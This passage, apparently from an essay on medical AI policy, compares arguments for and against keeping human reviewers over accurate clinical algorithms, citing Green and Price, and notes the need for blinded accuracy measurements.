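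Other critics respond to the same weakness by letting the most accurate algorithms work alone, whereas Green would restrict algorithms that need a reviewer to be safe. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the argument that where AI consistently outperforms doctors, a reviewer mainly adds errors by rejecting right answers. Price, too, favours systems that depend less on overstretched clinicians, partly because such systems could bring care to places with few specialists. To choose between these approaches, an agency would first have to measure how often the machine, the staff and the two together are right, using labels from people who had not seen the machine's output.
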